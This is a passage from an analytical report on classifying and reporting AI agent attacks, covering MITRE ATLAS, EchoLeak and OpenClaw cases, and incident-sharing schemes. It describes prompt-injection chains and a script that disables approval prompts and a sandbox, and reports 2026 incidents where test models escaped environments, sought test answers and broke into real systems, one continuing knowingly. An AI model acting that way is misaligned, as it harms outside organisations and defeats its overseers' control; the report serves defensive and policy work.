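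SSVC is probably a better fit than AIVSS for a company deciding what to do about its own agent, because it accounts for how the company uses the agent and doesn't turn rough judgements into decimals. It is less useful in a public CVE record, because the supplier can't answer the fourth question for every customer.

The existing tree would still need some changes for agents. It helps a company decide how urgently to fix a flaw, but when no patch fully fixes an agent, the company needs to decide whether to stop it from sending mail, require approval for its payments or switch it off. Adding a question about what the agent can do without approval would help the company choose. OWASP is drafting an SSVC approach for use alongside AIVSS, so companies may eventually have a tree designed for agents.

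## Classifying an attack in MITRE ATLAS and proposing additions

A severity score applies to one flaw in one product. The supplier of another office assistant also needs to know the attacker's method, because it might work on that supplier's product too. ATLAS is a catalogue of such methods, and since autumn 2025 MITRE has added many that are specific to agents.

### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out. The column lists techniques for reaching that goal, some of which have narrower sub-techniques. For example, AI Agent Context Poisoning has one sub-technique for the agent's memory and another for a single chat thread. MITRE also lists mitigations, which are defences against particular techniques, and case studies, which show the technique used at each step of a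 documented attack.

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* traces 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics to ATT&CK. The two unique to ATLAS are AI Model Access, which covers how much of the model the attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a copy of the model to practise on. In 2020, a Microsoft team testing the company's own defences used both. It queried an internal model often enough to build a copy and found inputs the copy handled badly. It then used those inputs to make the real model approve cloud resources it should have refused.

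Techniques also have a maturity rating, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The rating reflects the kind of evidence behind a technique. It doesn't show how often the technique works or how much damage it does.

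### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved several techniques. Some of their names include RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. An analyst might map the attack like this:

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
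| The attacker writes an email that Copilot is likely to retrieve when an employee asks about a certain subject | Resource Development | Retrieval Content Crafting |
| The email sits in the mailbox, among the material Copilot searches | Persistence | RAG Poisoning |
| The employee asks a question, and Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
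| Copilot retrieves internal documents | Collection | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases |
| Copilot's answer contains private data in a form that automatically sends it to the attacker | Exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering |

Another analyst could reasonably classify the third step as LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered instead, a sub-technique MITRE added in 2025, because the EchoLeak email had no effect until the employee asked a question.

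The attack on MailClerk would have similar middle steps but a different ending. MailClerk sent the customer list with its mail tool, which fits Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Restricting the addresses an agent can write to would have stopped MailClerk's leak but not EchoLeak, because Copilot's answer sent the data without using a mail tool.

This lets other suppliers use the mapping to check which of the five steps their own assistants would block or at least log. EchoLeak alone would support a rating of Demonstrated, since researchers showed that the attack worked on a real product and Microsoft knew of no affected customers.

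### Where the agent extension came from

Nichols and colleagues did not ask MITRE to extend ATLAS, but two of their requests would make it easier to use.

One proposal is for a standard map of an agent's parts. Network engineers have the OSI model, which divides communication into seven layers, from the physical connection up to the application. Analysts can combine it with ATT&CK to show which data flows an attacker uses at each stage of an attack. Nichols and colleagues want an equivalent for agents to complement descriptions of attacks. They admit that an agent's parts, such as its model, memory and tools, don't form a neat hierarchy, and that the map would have to change as developers add new parts.

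The other request is for a taxonomy of agent actions, such as running a search or charging a credit card. Each entry would state whether the action can cause harm, whether it is reversible, and whether it needs the user's approval. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it can't replace this taxonomy.

The extension came from Zenity, a company that sells security products for agents, and MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), a research centre with corporate members. Zenity had published the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source list of attack techniques, and worked with MITRE to adapt entries from it for ATLAS. CTID had started its Secure AI project in 2024. According to MITRE (2025), one of the project's aims was to speed up the development of ATLAS to meet industry's needs, including by identifying new threats to and from generative AI.

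### The first agent techniques

Zenity counts 14 additions from the first release, in autumn 2025, made up of seven techniques and seven sub-techniques. MITRE's list has 15 because it also includes LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered. MITRE also renamed an older technique from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

Most of the additions fall into four groups:

- Some make a lasting change to the agent. An attacker can plant false content in its memory or alter its configuration file, which affects every agent that shares the file.
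- Others let the attacker learn about the agent, including which data it can read, which tools it has, and which events activate it. An attacker who knows that MailClerk starts work whenever an email arrives doesn't have to wait for an employee to ask for help.
- Two involve stealing credentials, either from the agent's configuration or from internal documents that the agent can search.
- The rest use the agent to collect private data and send it out. The attacker can hide the data in an ordinary-looking action, such as updating a customer record.

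These entries are fairly easy to apply because each one names a part of the agent or something the attacker does with it. A team could check the list against its own agent's settings and note which attacks are possible.

### The first update of 2026

Zenity describes five techniques that it helped shape for the next update.

| Technique | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- |
| AI Service API | Uses an AI service's programming interface to hide malicious activity in legitimate traffic |
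| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Uses an agent to find passwords and keys in connected tools, such as SharePoint |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Places hostile or false content where an agent's tools will pick it up |
| AI Agent Clickbait | Designs a web page that lures a browsing agent into clicking a link or running code |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses the agent's tools to delete data |

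Zenity presents AI Agent Clickbait as a new class of attack. In its hypothetical example, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page with hidden instructions in the metadata, then downloads a file and opens it with an internal tool. But that is also an indirect prompt injection. The clickbait label seems more distinctive when the page's design misleads the agent, for instance with a button that looks like a required next step. Without a clear boundary between the two techniques, analysts could classify the same attack differently, which would make counts of each technique unreliable.

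The AI Service API technique came from the SesameOp case, in which a backdoor communicated with its operators through OpenAI's Assistants API, so its traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. The victim of such an attack doesn't need to run an agent. Including the technique makes ATLAS more useful to defenders who monitor AI traffic, but it also extends the catalogue from attacks on AI to attacks that only use AI services.

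### The OpenClaw investigation

In early 2026, MITRE conducted a rapid investigation of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Its staff took incidents that security researchers had reported, mapped each one to ATLAS, and combined the results into an attack graph. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the team used the graph to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on repeatedly. Blocking a chokepoint could stop several attacks at once.

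MITRE (2026) concluded that the most dangerous attacks may depend less on low-level bugs than on "high-level abuses of trust, configuration, and autonomy". In one example, a case study that PromptRiskDB reproduces, a malicious script changed OpenClaw's settings so that it no longer asked for approval before running commands. The script then turned off the sandbox, so commands ran on the host machine instead of inside a container. As with Amazon's Strands tools, an attacker could use an ordinary setting to remove a safeguard.

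The chokepoints are a reasonable place to start, but the evidence for them is thin. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) says MITRE documented four cases and mapped seven new techniques. With so few cases, one more could change which techniques look essential. The cases also came from the security community's reports, so they may overrepresent attacks that researchers like to test compared with those criminals prefer.

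OpenClaw's community maintains a draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, that applies ATLAS to the agent's core software, its connections to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and its marketplace for skills.

### How large ATLAS has become

The latest ATLAS release with published counts is 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026. MITRE has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so the totals in December are probably higher.

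| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE (2021), and CyberDefenders gives the totals for May 2026. EC-Council, a training organisation, lists the same numbers of tactics and case studies, and 35 mitigations, up from 26 in September 2025. In those eight months, MITRE added about as many techniques as ATLAS had at launch.

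Some of this growth comes from new attacks, and some from finer distinctions between known ones. ATLAS now has separate entries for stealing credentials from an agent's configuration, its document collection and its tools. Separate entries help if each attack requires a different defence. But a larger catalogue takes longer to search, and the number of entries is a poor measure of how much more dangerous agents have become.

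### What is still missing

Assessments of ATLAS disagree about attacks on groups of agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compares ATLAS with other security frameworks and finds its coverage strongest in three areas: prompt injection and attacks on retrieved documents, model training and the supply chain, and the abuse of trust between agents. It rates ATLAS as the most comprehensive of the threat catalogues it reviewed for models and their supply chain. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), by contrast, lists agent orchestration, content safety, and attacks that combine text with images or other media as gaps in ATLAS.

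The disagreement may depend on what counts as coverage. The multi-agent study discusses Impersonation and Masquerading, two broad techniques that MITRE added in spring 2025. An analyst can file a forged message from one agent to another under Impersonation, so the threat is covered in a sense. But such a general entry would do little to help someone designing a multi-agent system decide which messages to check.

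MITRE's autumn list and Zenity's account of the next update together contain 20 agent entries, none of which is specifically about messages between agents. MITRE may have added some in a later release. The main security benchmarks don't test such messages either, so a company that relied on both ATLAS and the benchmarks could easily overlook attacks made through them.

The multi-agent study praises ATLAS largely for techniques from spring 2025, so its rating probably understates what ATLAS now offers for agents. The study singles out four techniques for attacking an agent's document collection, including planting false entries and finding out which documents the agent searches.

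Cisco also objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. That is partly true, since even a Feasible technique must have worked in research. But the requirement keeps speculation out, and a well-designed laboratory test is usually enough to meet it. Cisco also complains that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls. The SAFE-AI report partly fills this gap by mapping ATLAS threats to the US government's standard list of security controls. Cisco was presenting its own framework, so it had an interest in finding gaps in others.

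*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) looks for omissions more systematically by comparing ATLAS with cases from the AI Incident Database, research papers, and machine learning software projects. For the software projects, it collects CVE IDs from GitHub issues and uses NVD data to identify the faulty component, the possible attack and the severity.

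Comparing ATLAS with real incidents and software is a good way to look for gaps, but the three sources need different treatment. A flaw in one software library belongs in CVE and is a gap in ATLAS only if it reveals a method of attack that ATLAS lacks. An incident may have no attacker, in which case there is no technique to add to ATLAS.

### New tactics, or ATT&CK beside ATLAS

ATLAS could give agents their own tactics as well as their own techniques. A tactic called "Agent Hijacking", for example, would put the main attacks in one column, where a team new to the subject could find them quickly. It would also highlight that, unusually, the attacker often has no account or malware and works entirely through the agent's permissions.

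But a tactic is an attacker's goal, and attackers who hijack agents mostly have familiar goals, such as stealing data, keeping their access or causing damage. MITRE's September 2025 release added agent techniques but no new tactics. In the OpenClaw case, MITRE classified turning off the sandbox under Privilege Escalation, which has been an ATT&CK tactic for years. A hijacking tactic would also overlap with almost every other tactic, because hijacking an agent is usually a means to another goal.

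The better option for now is to use ATLAS and ATT&CK together. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends describing the attack on the AI with ATLAS and the steps around it with ATT&CK. For example, an attacker might poison a document collection, use the resulting injection to make an agent query a database, and then use a stolen password to move further into the company's network. ATLAS covers the first two steps well, and ATT&CK has more detail on the third. Since ATLAS links its shared tactics to their ATT&CK equivalents, an analyst can describe the whole attack as one chain.

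The boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS is becoming less clear. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques for company networks. It also added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. Anthropic used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious use of its models. These attackers used AI as a tool, whereas MITRE designed ATLAS mainly for attacks in which AI is the target. MITRE put SesameOp in ATLAS, although it is closer to an attack that uses AI as a tool.

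MITRE could divide the work between ATT&CK and ATLAS according to their different standards of evidence. MITRE's *Contribute*, the guide for people who want to add to ATT&CK, excludes laboratory demonstrations and anything seen only in security exercises. It also says ATT&CK's content changes roughly every six months. ATLAS accepts such demonstrations and changes monthly, so defenders can learn about new techniques from it earlier. MITRE could add a technique to ATLAS first and link it to an ATT&CK entry once attackers start using it. The two teams would have to keep the links current, or their descriptions of the same behaviour would diverge.

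### How to propose an addition

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study, and the Secure AI project built new submission forms. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the ATLAS website checks an uploaded case study against a schema, a file that sets out the required format. This check can catch a missing field but can't show whether the attack happened or whether the contributor chose the right techniques. MITRE uses outside submissions, including one that led to a case study in the September 2025 release.

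For a new technique, ATT&CK's guide is a good model even though its standard of evidence is stricter. It asks contributors for a short description, public references, the closest existing techniques and an explanation of what is different. A proposal to fill the gap in ATLAS on messages between agents might look like this:

| Part of the proposal | Draft |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Rewriting messages between agents |
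| Tactic | Execution |
| Description | The attacker intercepts a message between cooperating agents and changes it so that the recipient does what the attacker wants |
| Closest entries | Impersonation in ATLAS; Adversary-in-the-Middle in ATT&CK |
| Difference | The sender is genuine, and a small change in ordinary wording can redirect the recipient |
| Evidence | Published research on the Agent-in-the-Middle attack |
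| Suggested maturity | Feasible |
| Mitigation | Sign each message, so that the recipient's program can detect changes |

A reviewer might still reject the proposal because ATT&CK already covers intercepted messages. The contributor's best reply would be that ordinary software usually expects messages in a fixed format, while an agent may act on almost any text. If that didn't persuade the reviewer, the contributor could reasonably submit a case study instead, documenting the attack with existing techniques.

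MITRE publishes the releases, so its ATLAS team presumably makes the final decision. MITRE appears to have no public rules on who reviews a submission, how long a review takes, or how to appeal a rejection. The CVE Program, by comparison, has detailed rules and a dispute process. ATLAS may need less formality, since rejecting a technique doesn't leave a particular product without a public warning. But publishing brief reasons for rejections would help contributors and show whether MITRE treats submissions consistently.

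### Vendors and neutrality

CTID has contributed heavily to ATLAS's recent growth. Cunningham and Dotter say its Secure AI project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. They thank 16 organisations, including five banks, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, Microsoft, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list, although model developers see many attacks that nobody else sees.

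Individuals can't join CTID. In *Individual Contributors*, MITRE encourages them to use the centre's work, send feedback and take part in projects. An independent researcher can therefore submit a technique but has less opportunity than a member company to influence what the centre studies.

Zenity's contributions are valuable but also create a conflict of interest. The company had already catalogued attacks on agents, and MITRE would probably have taken longer alone. However, Zenity also tells security managers that buyers increasingly ask whether a product's detections map to ATLAS, and calls this alignment a "procurement signal". A vendor that helps write the list has an advantage when customers use it to compare products. The vendor also has a reason to propose techniques that its product detects, and less reason to propose ones that only a model developer could prevent.

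There is no evidence that this has distorted ATLAS. The agent techniques describe plausible attacks, and anyone can inspect the data. The greater risk is probably that buyers will judge a product by the number of techniques it covers. CTID, whose research programme Sundar leads, found that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in how well a product detects them. The same is likely true of ATLAS. A product that recognises one old phrasing of a prompt injection could claim to cover the technique and still miss most new attacks.

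In February, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support the integrity and long-term future of ATT&CK. ATLAS apparently has no council of its own. Creating one, or extending the ATT&CK council's remit to cover ATLAS, would be worthwhile now that ATLAS influences what companies buy. MITRE could also list the proposer and supporting evidence beside each technique, so that readers can judge how much the catalogue depends on any one vendor.

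## Reporting incidents that involve several companies

In several of the most serious AI agent incidents of 2026, agents that developers were testing broke into other companies' systems, partly because of decisions and misunderstandings at the companies running the tests. A CVE record names a flawed product, and an ATLAS technique describes what an attacker does. But these incidents had no outside attacker, and fixing any single product would not have prevented the harm.

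### The test escapes of 2026

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of a test environment that had no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. On the way, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, another company's program that supplied the test environment with software packages. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models had also reached systems belonging to others, including a customer of Modal Labs.

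The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. One model published harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

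Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that in such cases there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish. This fairly describes the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, but it is only partly true of the Hugging Face breach, because the Artifactory flaw was an ordinary vulnerability that its maker could fix.

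But a CVE record for Artifactory would leave out much of what other AI developers needed to know. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff let the test continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their normal tools failed. Another developer could have the same problems even if it didn't use Artifactory.

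### What a report on an agent should contain

An attack on an agent in everyday use can involve just as many companies. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) propose what a security incident report should record in such a case. The lead authors, Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, drew on the expertise of 23 co-authors from universities and industry. Several of the paper's authors, including Grosse, also wrote *Mind the Gap*, so the two papers are not independent.

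They mainly argue that an agent incident unfolds over many steps, whereas a failure of a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output. Each part of an agent can work as intended while the combination causes harm. They list 17 elements to record. The table groups them and applies them to the theft of the customer list through MailClerk, the hypothetical office agent. The last column is a guess at which company would have the evidence.

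| Elements | What to record | In the MailClerk case | Who probably has it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime trace | Messages, the model's reasoning, and each tool call with its inputs and results | The steps from reading the email to sending the list | MailClerk's supplier, though the model's developer may withhold the full reasoning |
| Memory and outside data | Everything the agent read, where it came from, and every change it wrote | The hostile email, and any note MailClerk saved from it | The firm and the supplier |
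| Autonomy | What the design allowed, and what the agent did unsupervised | MailClerk could send mail without approval, and did | The supplier |
| Tools | The tools available, and those the agent used | It could read mail, open files and send mail, and it used all three tools | The supplier |
| Identity and delegation | Who started the task, and whose permissions the agent used | The employee asked for drafts, and MailClerk sent mail in the employee's name | The firm |
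| Cooperating agents | The planned arrangement, the actual one, and the messages between agents | None | Nobody |

No company in the table could write a complete report alone. The firm's mail server might record only that the employee sent a customer list to a stranger, which would look like theft. An outside researcher who worked out what had happened might have to contact each company separately, unless a shared form such as FLARE-AI's reached them all.

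The most useful idea in the list is to record both what the agent could do and what it did. A CVE record with the extra details suggested earlier would cover what the agent could do. Recording what it did shows which permission mattered in the incident, and so which one to remove.

The list is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it on a real incident. It also leaves large questions open, including which of the 17 elements should be compulsory. A small firm would struggle to provide them all, and a form that asks for too much may discourage people from reporting.

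Another question is how long to keep the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. If an attacker used an email to plant a false note in an agent's memory in January, and the note first caused harm in September, the log of that email might be gone.

Investigators also need records they can interpret. A log might show where on a web page an agent clicked but not the important fact, that it clicked "approve". The paper leaves open how to tell, even with good records, whether an incident could happen again in a different agent. It also leaves open whether it counts as a security incident when an agent faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction from its authorised user.

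### When the report is a security risk

A complete log of MailClerk's work would contain the stolen customer list and probably some of the employee's private mail. The 17 elements also include authentication tokens, which can work like passwords, so anyone who obtained the report before the firm cancelled those tokens might get the same access as MailClerk.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe several ways to abuse a reporting system:

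- An attacker who knows what the logs record can design an attack that doesn't show up in them, or get the hijacked agent to alter them.
- Someone can attack a company because it has a duty to report, hoping that the report will reveal trade secrets.
- False reports can expose real ones. Suppose an exchange publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports. A competitor could file four false ones, and if the category then appeared, it would know that somebody had filed a real one.
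- An attacker can hijack an agent that writes or analyses reports. This seems especially plausible for prompt injection, because the report may well include the hostile text.

The paper gives no examples of attacks on an AI incident reporting system, so these are possibilities to design against. Tampering with logs is perhaps the most plausible. Axios reported that agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool during the OpenAI incident, although that doesn't mean they altered any records.

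As a partial solution, companies could preserve detailed evidence but disclose only some of it, with different versions for the public, researchers and a court. The paper suggests that standard reports replace free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain several incidents. This protects the reporter but makes the reports less detailed. A report labelled "indirect prompt injection" would not identify the firm that used MailClerk, but another supplier wouldn't learn from it to check for white text below an email signature.

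### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect such reports. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among SAFE's contributors. The alliance had more than 120 member organisations by then, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* names Amazon, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Visa among them. Joining the alliance does not mean accepting SAFE's rules, which are still a draft. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members in August.

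According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, SAFE's members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information. They would also report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission, and certain near misses. The draft sets this timetable:

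- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.
- They send SAFE an initial confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Members would also preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares the harness, the software that runs the agent and can monitor its actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

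The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report a break-in even if its agent had mistaken the target for part of a simulation. The rule is sensible because the victim's data is exposed either way. It also avoids arguments about what a model believed, which can be hard to settle. In Anthropic's three incidents, one model recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. The third stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

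Anthropic would probably have met SAFE's first deadline. It identified all three incidents on Friday 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on Monday and published its account on Thursday, the fourth business day. But if the deadline runs from discovery, it does nothing about the three months in which nobody noticed the first incident, so the scheme still depends on companies reading their own logs. OpenAI's alert of 27 June might have counted as a near miss, but only if the staff on duty had understood its importance.

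In September, the alliance became part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Linux Foundation, 2026). SAFE has apparently not started, because the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents it as a request for comments.

### MITRE's scheme and the EU's duties

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates two activities that SAFE combines. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority within a fixed time. SAFE would set fixed deadlines, but the reports would go to an industry exchange, with government agencies as observers.

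MITRE's AI Incident Sharing has an advantage over SAFE because it already exists. It began in 2024, and organisations submit incidents voluntarily through a website. MITRE then shares anonymised data with a group of participants. Pustozerova and colleagues note that MITRE's earlier work on incident reports covers AI systems in general and lacks details specific to agents.

EU law can require companies to report incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems. The code of practice for general-purpose AI covers developers of the most capable models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The deadlines below come from the Act as adopted in 2024 and the code of July 2025, and run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

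| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE (draft) | Members | SAFE and the affected organisations | Four business days for the first report, 90 days for an update on repairs | A preliminary report within 30 days, when appropriate, and general recommendations |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation, voluntarily | MITRE | No deadline | No routine publication of individual reports; participants receive anonymised data |
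| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | Usually 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No routine publication |
| Code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | No routine publication |

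The duty to report under Article 73 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't affect the code, which rests on a separate part of the Act.

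Even after those dates, Article 73 would not cover many attacks on agents. It applies when an incident causes a serious harm listed in the Act, such as injury or damage to property, so an attacker taking control of an agent would not be enough. It would not cover EchoLeak unless the leak led to such a harm. MailClerk is probably not a high-risk system in the first place.

Where a report goes can depend on how many companies built the agent. A company that made both the agent and the model behind it reports to the AI Office. A supplier like MailClerk's, which uses another company's model, would report to a national authority. A national authority investigating one agent might therefore not learn that the AI Office had received a similar report about the model's developer, unless the two shared their reports.

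OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but Californian officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for compulsory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. It recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use.

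### Confidential reports and public lessons

Companies have good reasons not to disclose incidents. A month after OpenAI's disclosure, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that reports an incident. Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but supporting a draft is easier than reporting a break-in by your own agent.

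SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina describes clipping restricted airspace after mishearing a radio message. He reported it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and protected his identity. Filing promptly also gave him limited immunity from the aviation regulator. An industry exchange like SAFE can't grant immunity from regulators or lawsuits.

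The best argument for publication is that OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records in July, where it found three incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. A confidential report to SAFE might not have reached Anthropic, which was outside the alliance. Anthropic then published enough for other developers to check their own test environments, but withheld most transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

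Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making lessons public, as NASA does with its anonymised database and safety bulletins. Exceptions would be narrow, documented and temporary, and the company involved would not decide alone whether publication was safe. SAFE's draft is weaker here because it requires a public report only "when appropriate" and subject to legal and security constraints. Anonymity may also work poorly when there are only a few well-known AI developers, since many readers would have guessed which company had broken into Hugging Face.

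Voluntary reporting is also more limited for AI than for aviation. In a reader comment on Accascina's article, Justin Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane without the pilot's help, whereas outsiders mostly learn about AI incidents when a company chooses to tell them. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's disclosures.

A narrower protection might be easier to accept. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for early and candid reports. One version would stop regulators from using a voluntary report as evidence against the company that filed it, but regulators could still investigate by other means and victims could still sue. Reports of serious break-ins would need to be compulsory, because a company has the most to hide when the harm is greatest. Near misses could be reported voluntarily under the safe harbour. *Designing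 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and also considers compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels together. EU aviation law already combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, with rules on removing names and on not punishing people for reporting.

Investigating an incident matters as much as reporting it. OpenAI brought in the evaluators METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour, and Anthropic began discussing a review with METR. Outside review is valuable, but in both cases the company under review chose the reviewer. Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That may be right, but it is also the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells the models. For an incident this serious, someone other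 than the developer should choose the investigator and decide which findings to publish.

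## Keeping the catalogue accurate as AI multiplies reports

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents involving their own agents, so incident databases tend to receive too few reports. The CVE list, by contrast, received far more reports in 2026 than anyone could check properly. Many of the reports were written with AI or described flaws found with it. A report of the MailClerk flaw would wait in the same queue to be checked.

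### How fast the list is growing

The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to these totals:

| Year | CVE records published | Change from the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 24,647 | |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% so far |

The 2026 total passed 67,000 in September, and about two-thirds of the year's records date from July or later. November had 17,223, compared with a monthly average of about 4,000 in 2025. In February, FIRST forecast 59,427 for the whole year, and by mid-year it had raised its forecast to about 66,000, according to SecurityBrief (2026).

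Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of the causes, and a CVE record doesn't have to state how the flaw was found. More reporting explains much of the growth early in the year. Some existing CNAs became far more active, with SecurityBrief giving year-on-year increases of 449% for GitHub's security advisories and 3,119% for VulnCheck's work as a CNA. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out that both organisations also added records for old flaws. New CNAs can't account for the early growth, since the total rose only from 502 at the end of March to a little over 530 in August.

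Those explanations date from the middle of the year, before most of the increase. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) predicted 5,593 CVEs for November, less than a third of the actual number, and warned that even this could be too high if GitHub ran out of old flaws to add.

Better tools also contribute, because they speed up reproducing a flaw and drafting its record. The effect of AI on discovery is harder to measure. The count began climbing steeply after April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities on its own. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI (2026) reports that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June was more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. That figure probably covers a selected group of suppliers, because Epoch AI's table for all CNAs shows a rise of only about 40%, from 2,926 in March to 4,125 in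 June.

Few CVEs can be traced directly to an AI company's own searches. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by 2 November, but these and its other findings had led to only 230 CVE records, about 0.3% of those published in the first ten months of the year. This count excludes flaws found by Anthropic's partners, other AI companies and everyone else who searches with a model. AI-assisted discovery is probably the main cause of the rise since July, but the evidence for this is mostly timing.

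### The forum of July 2026

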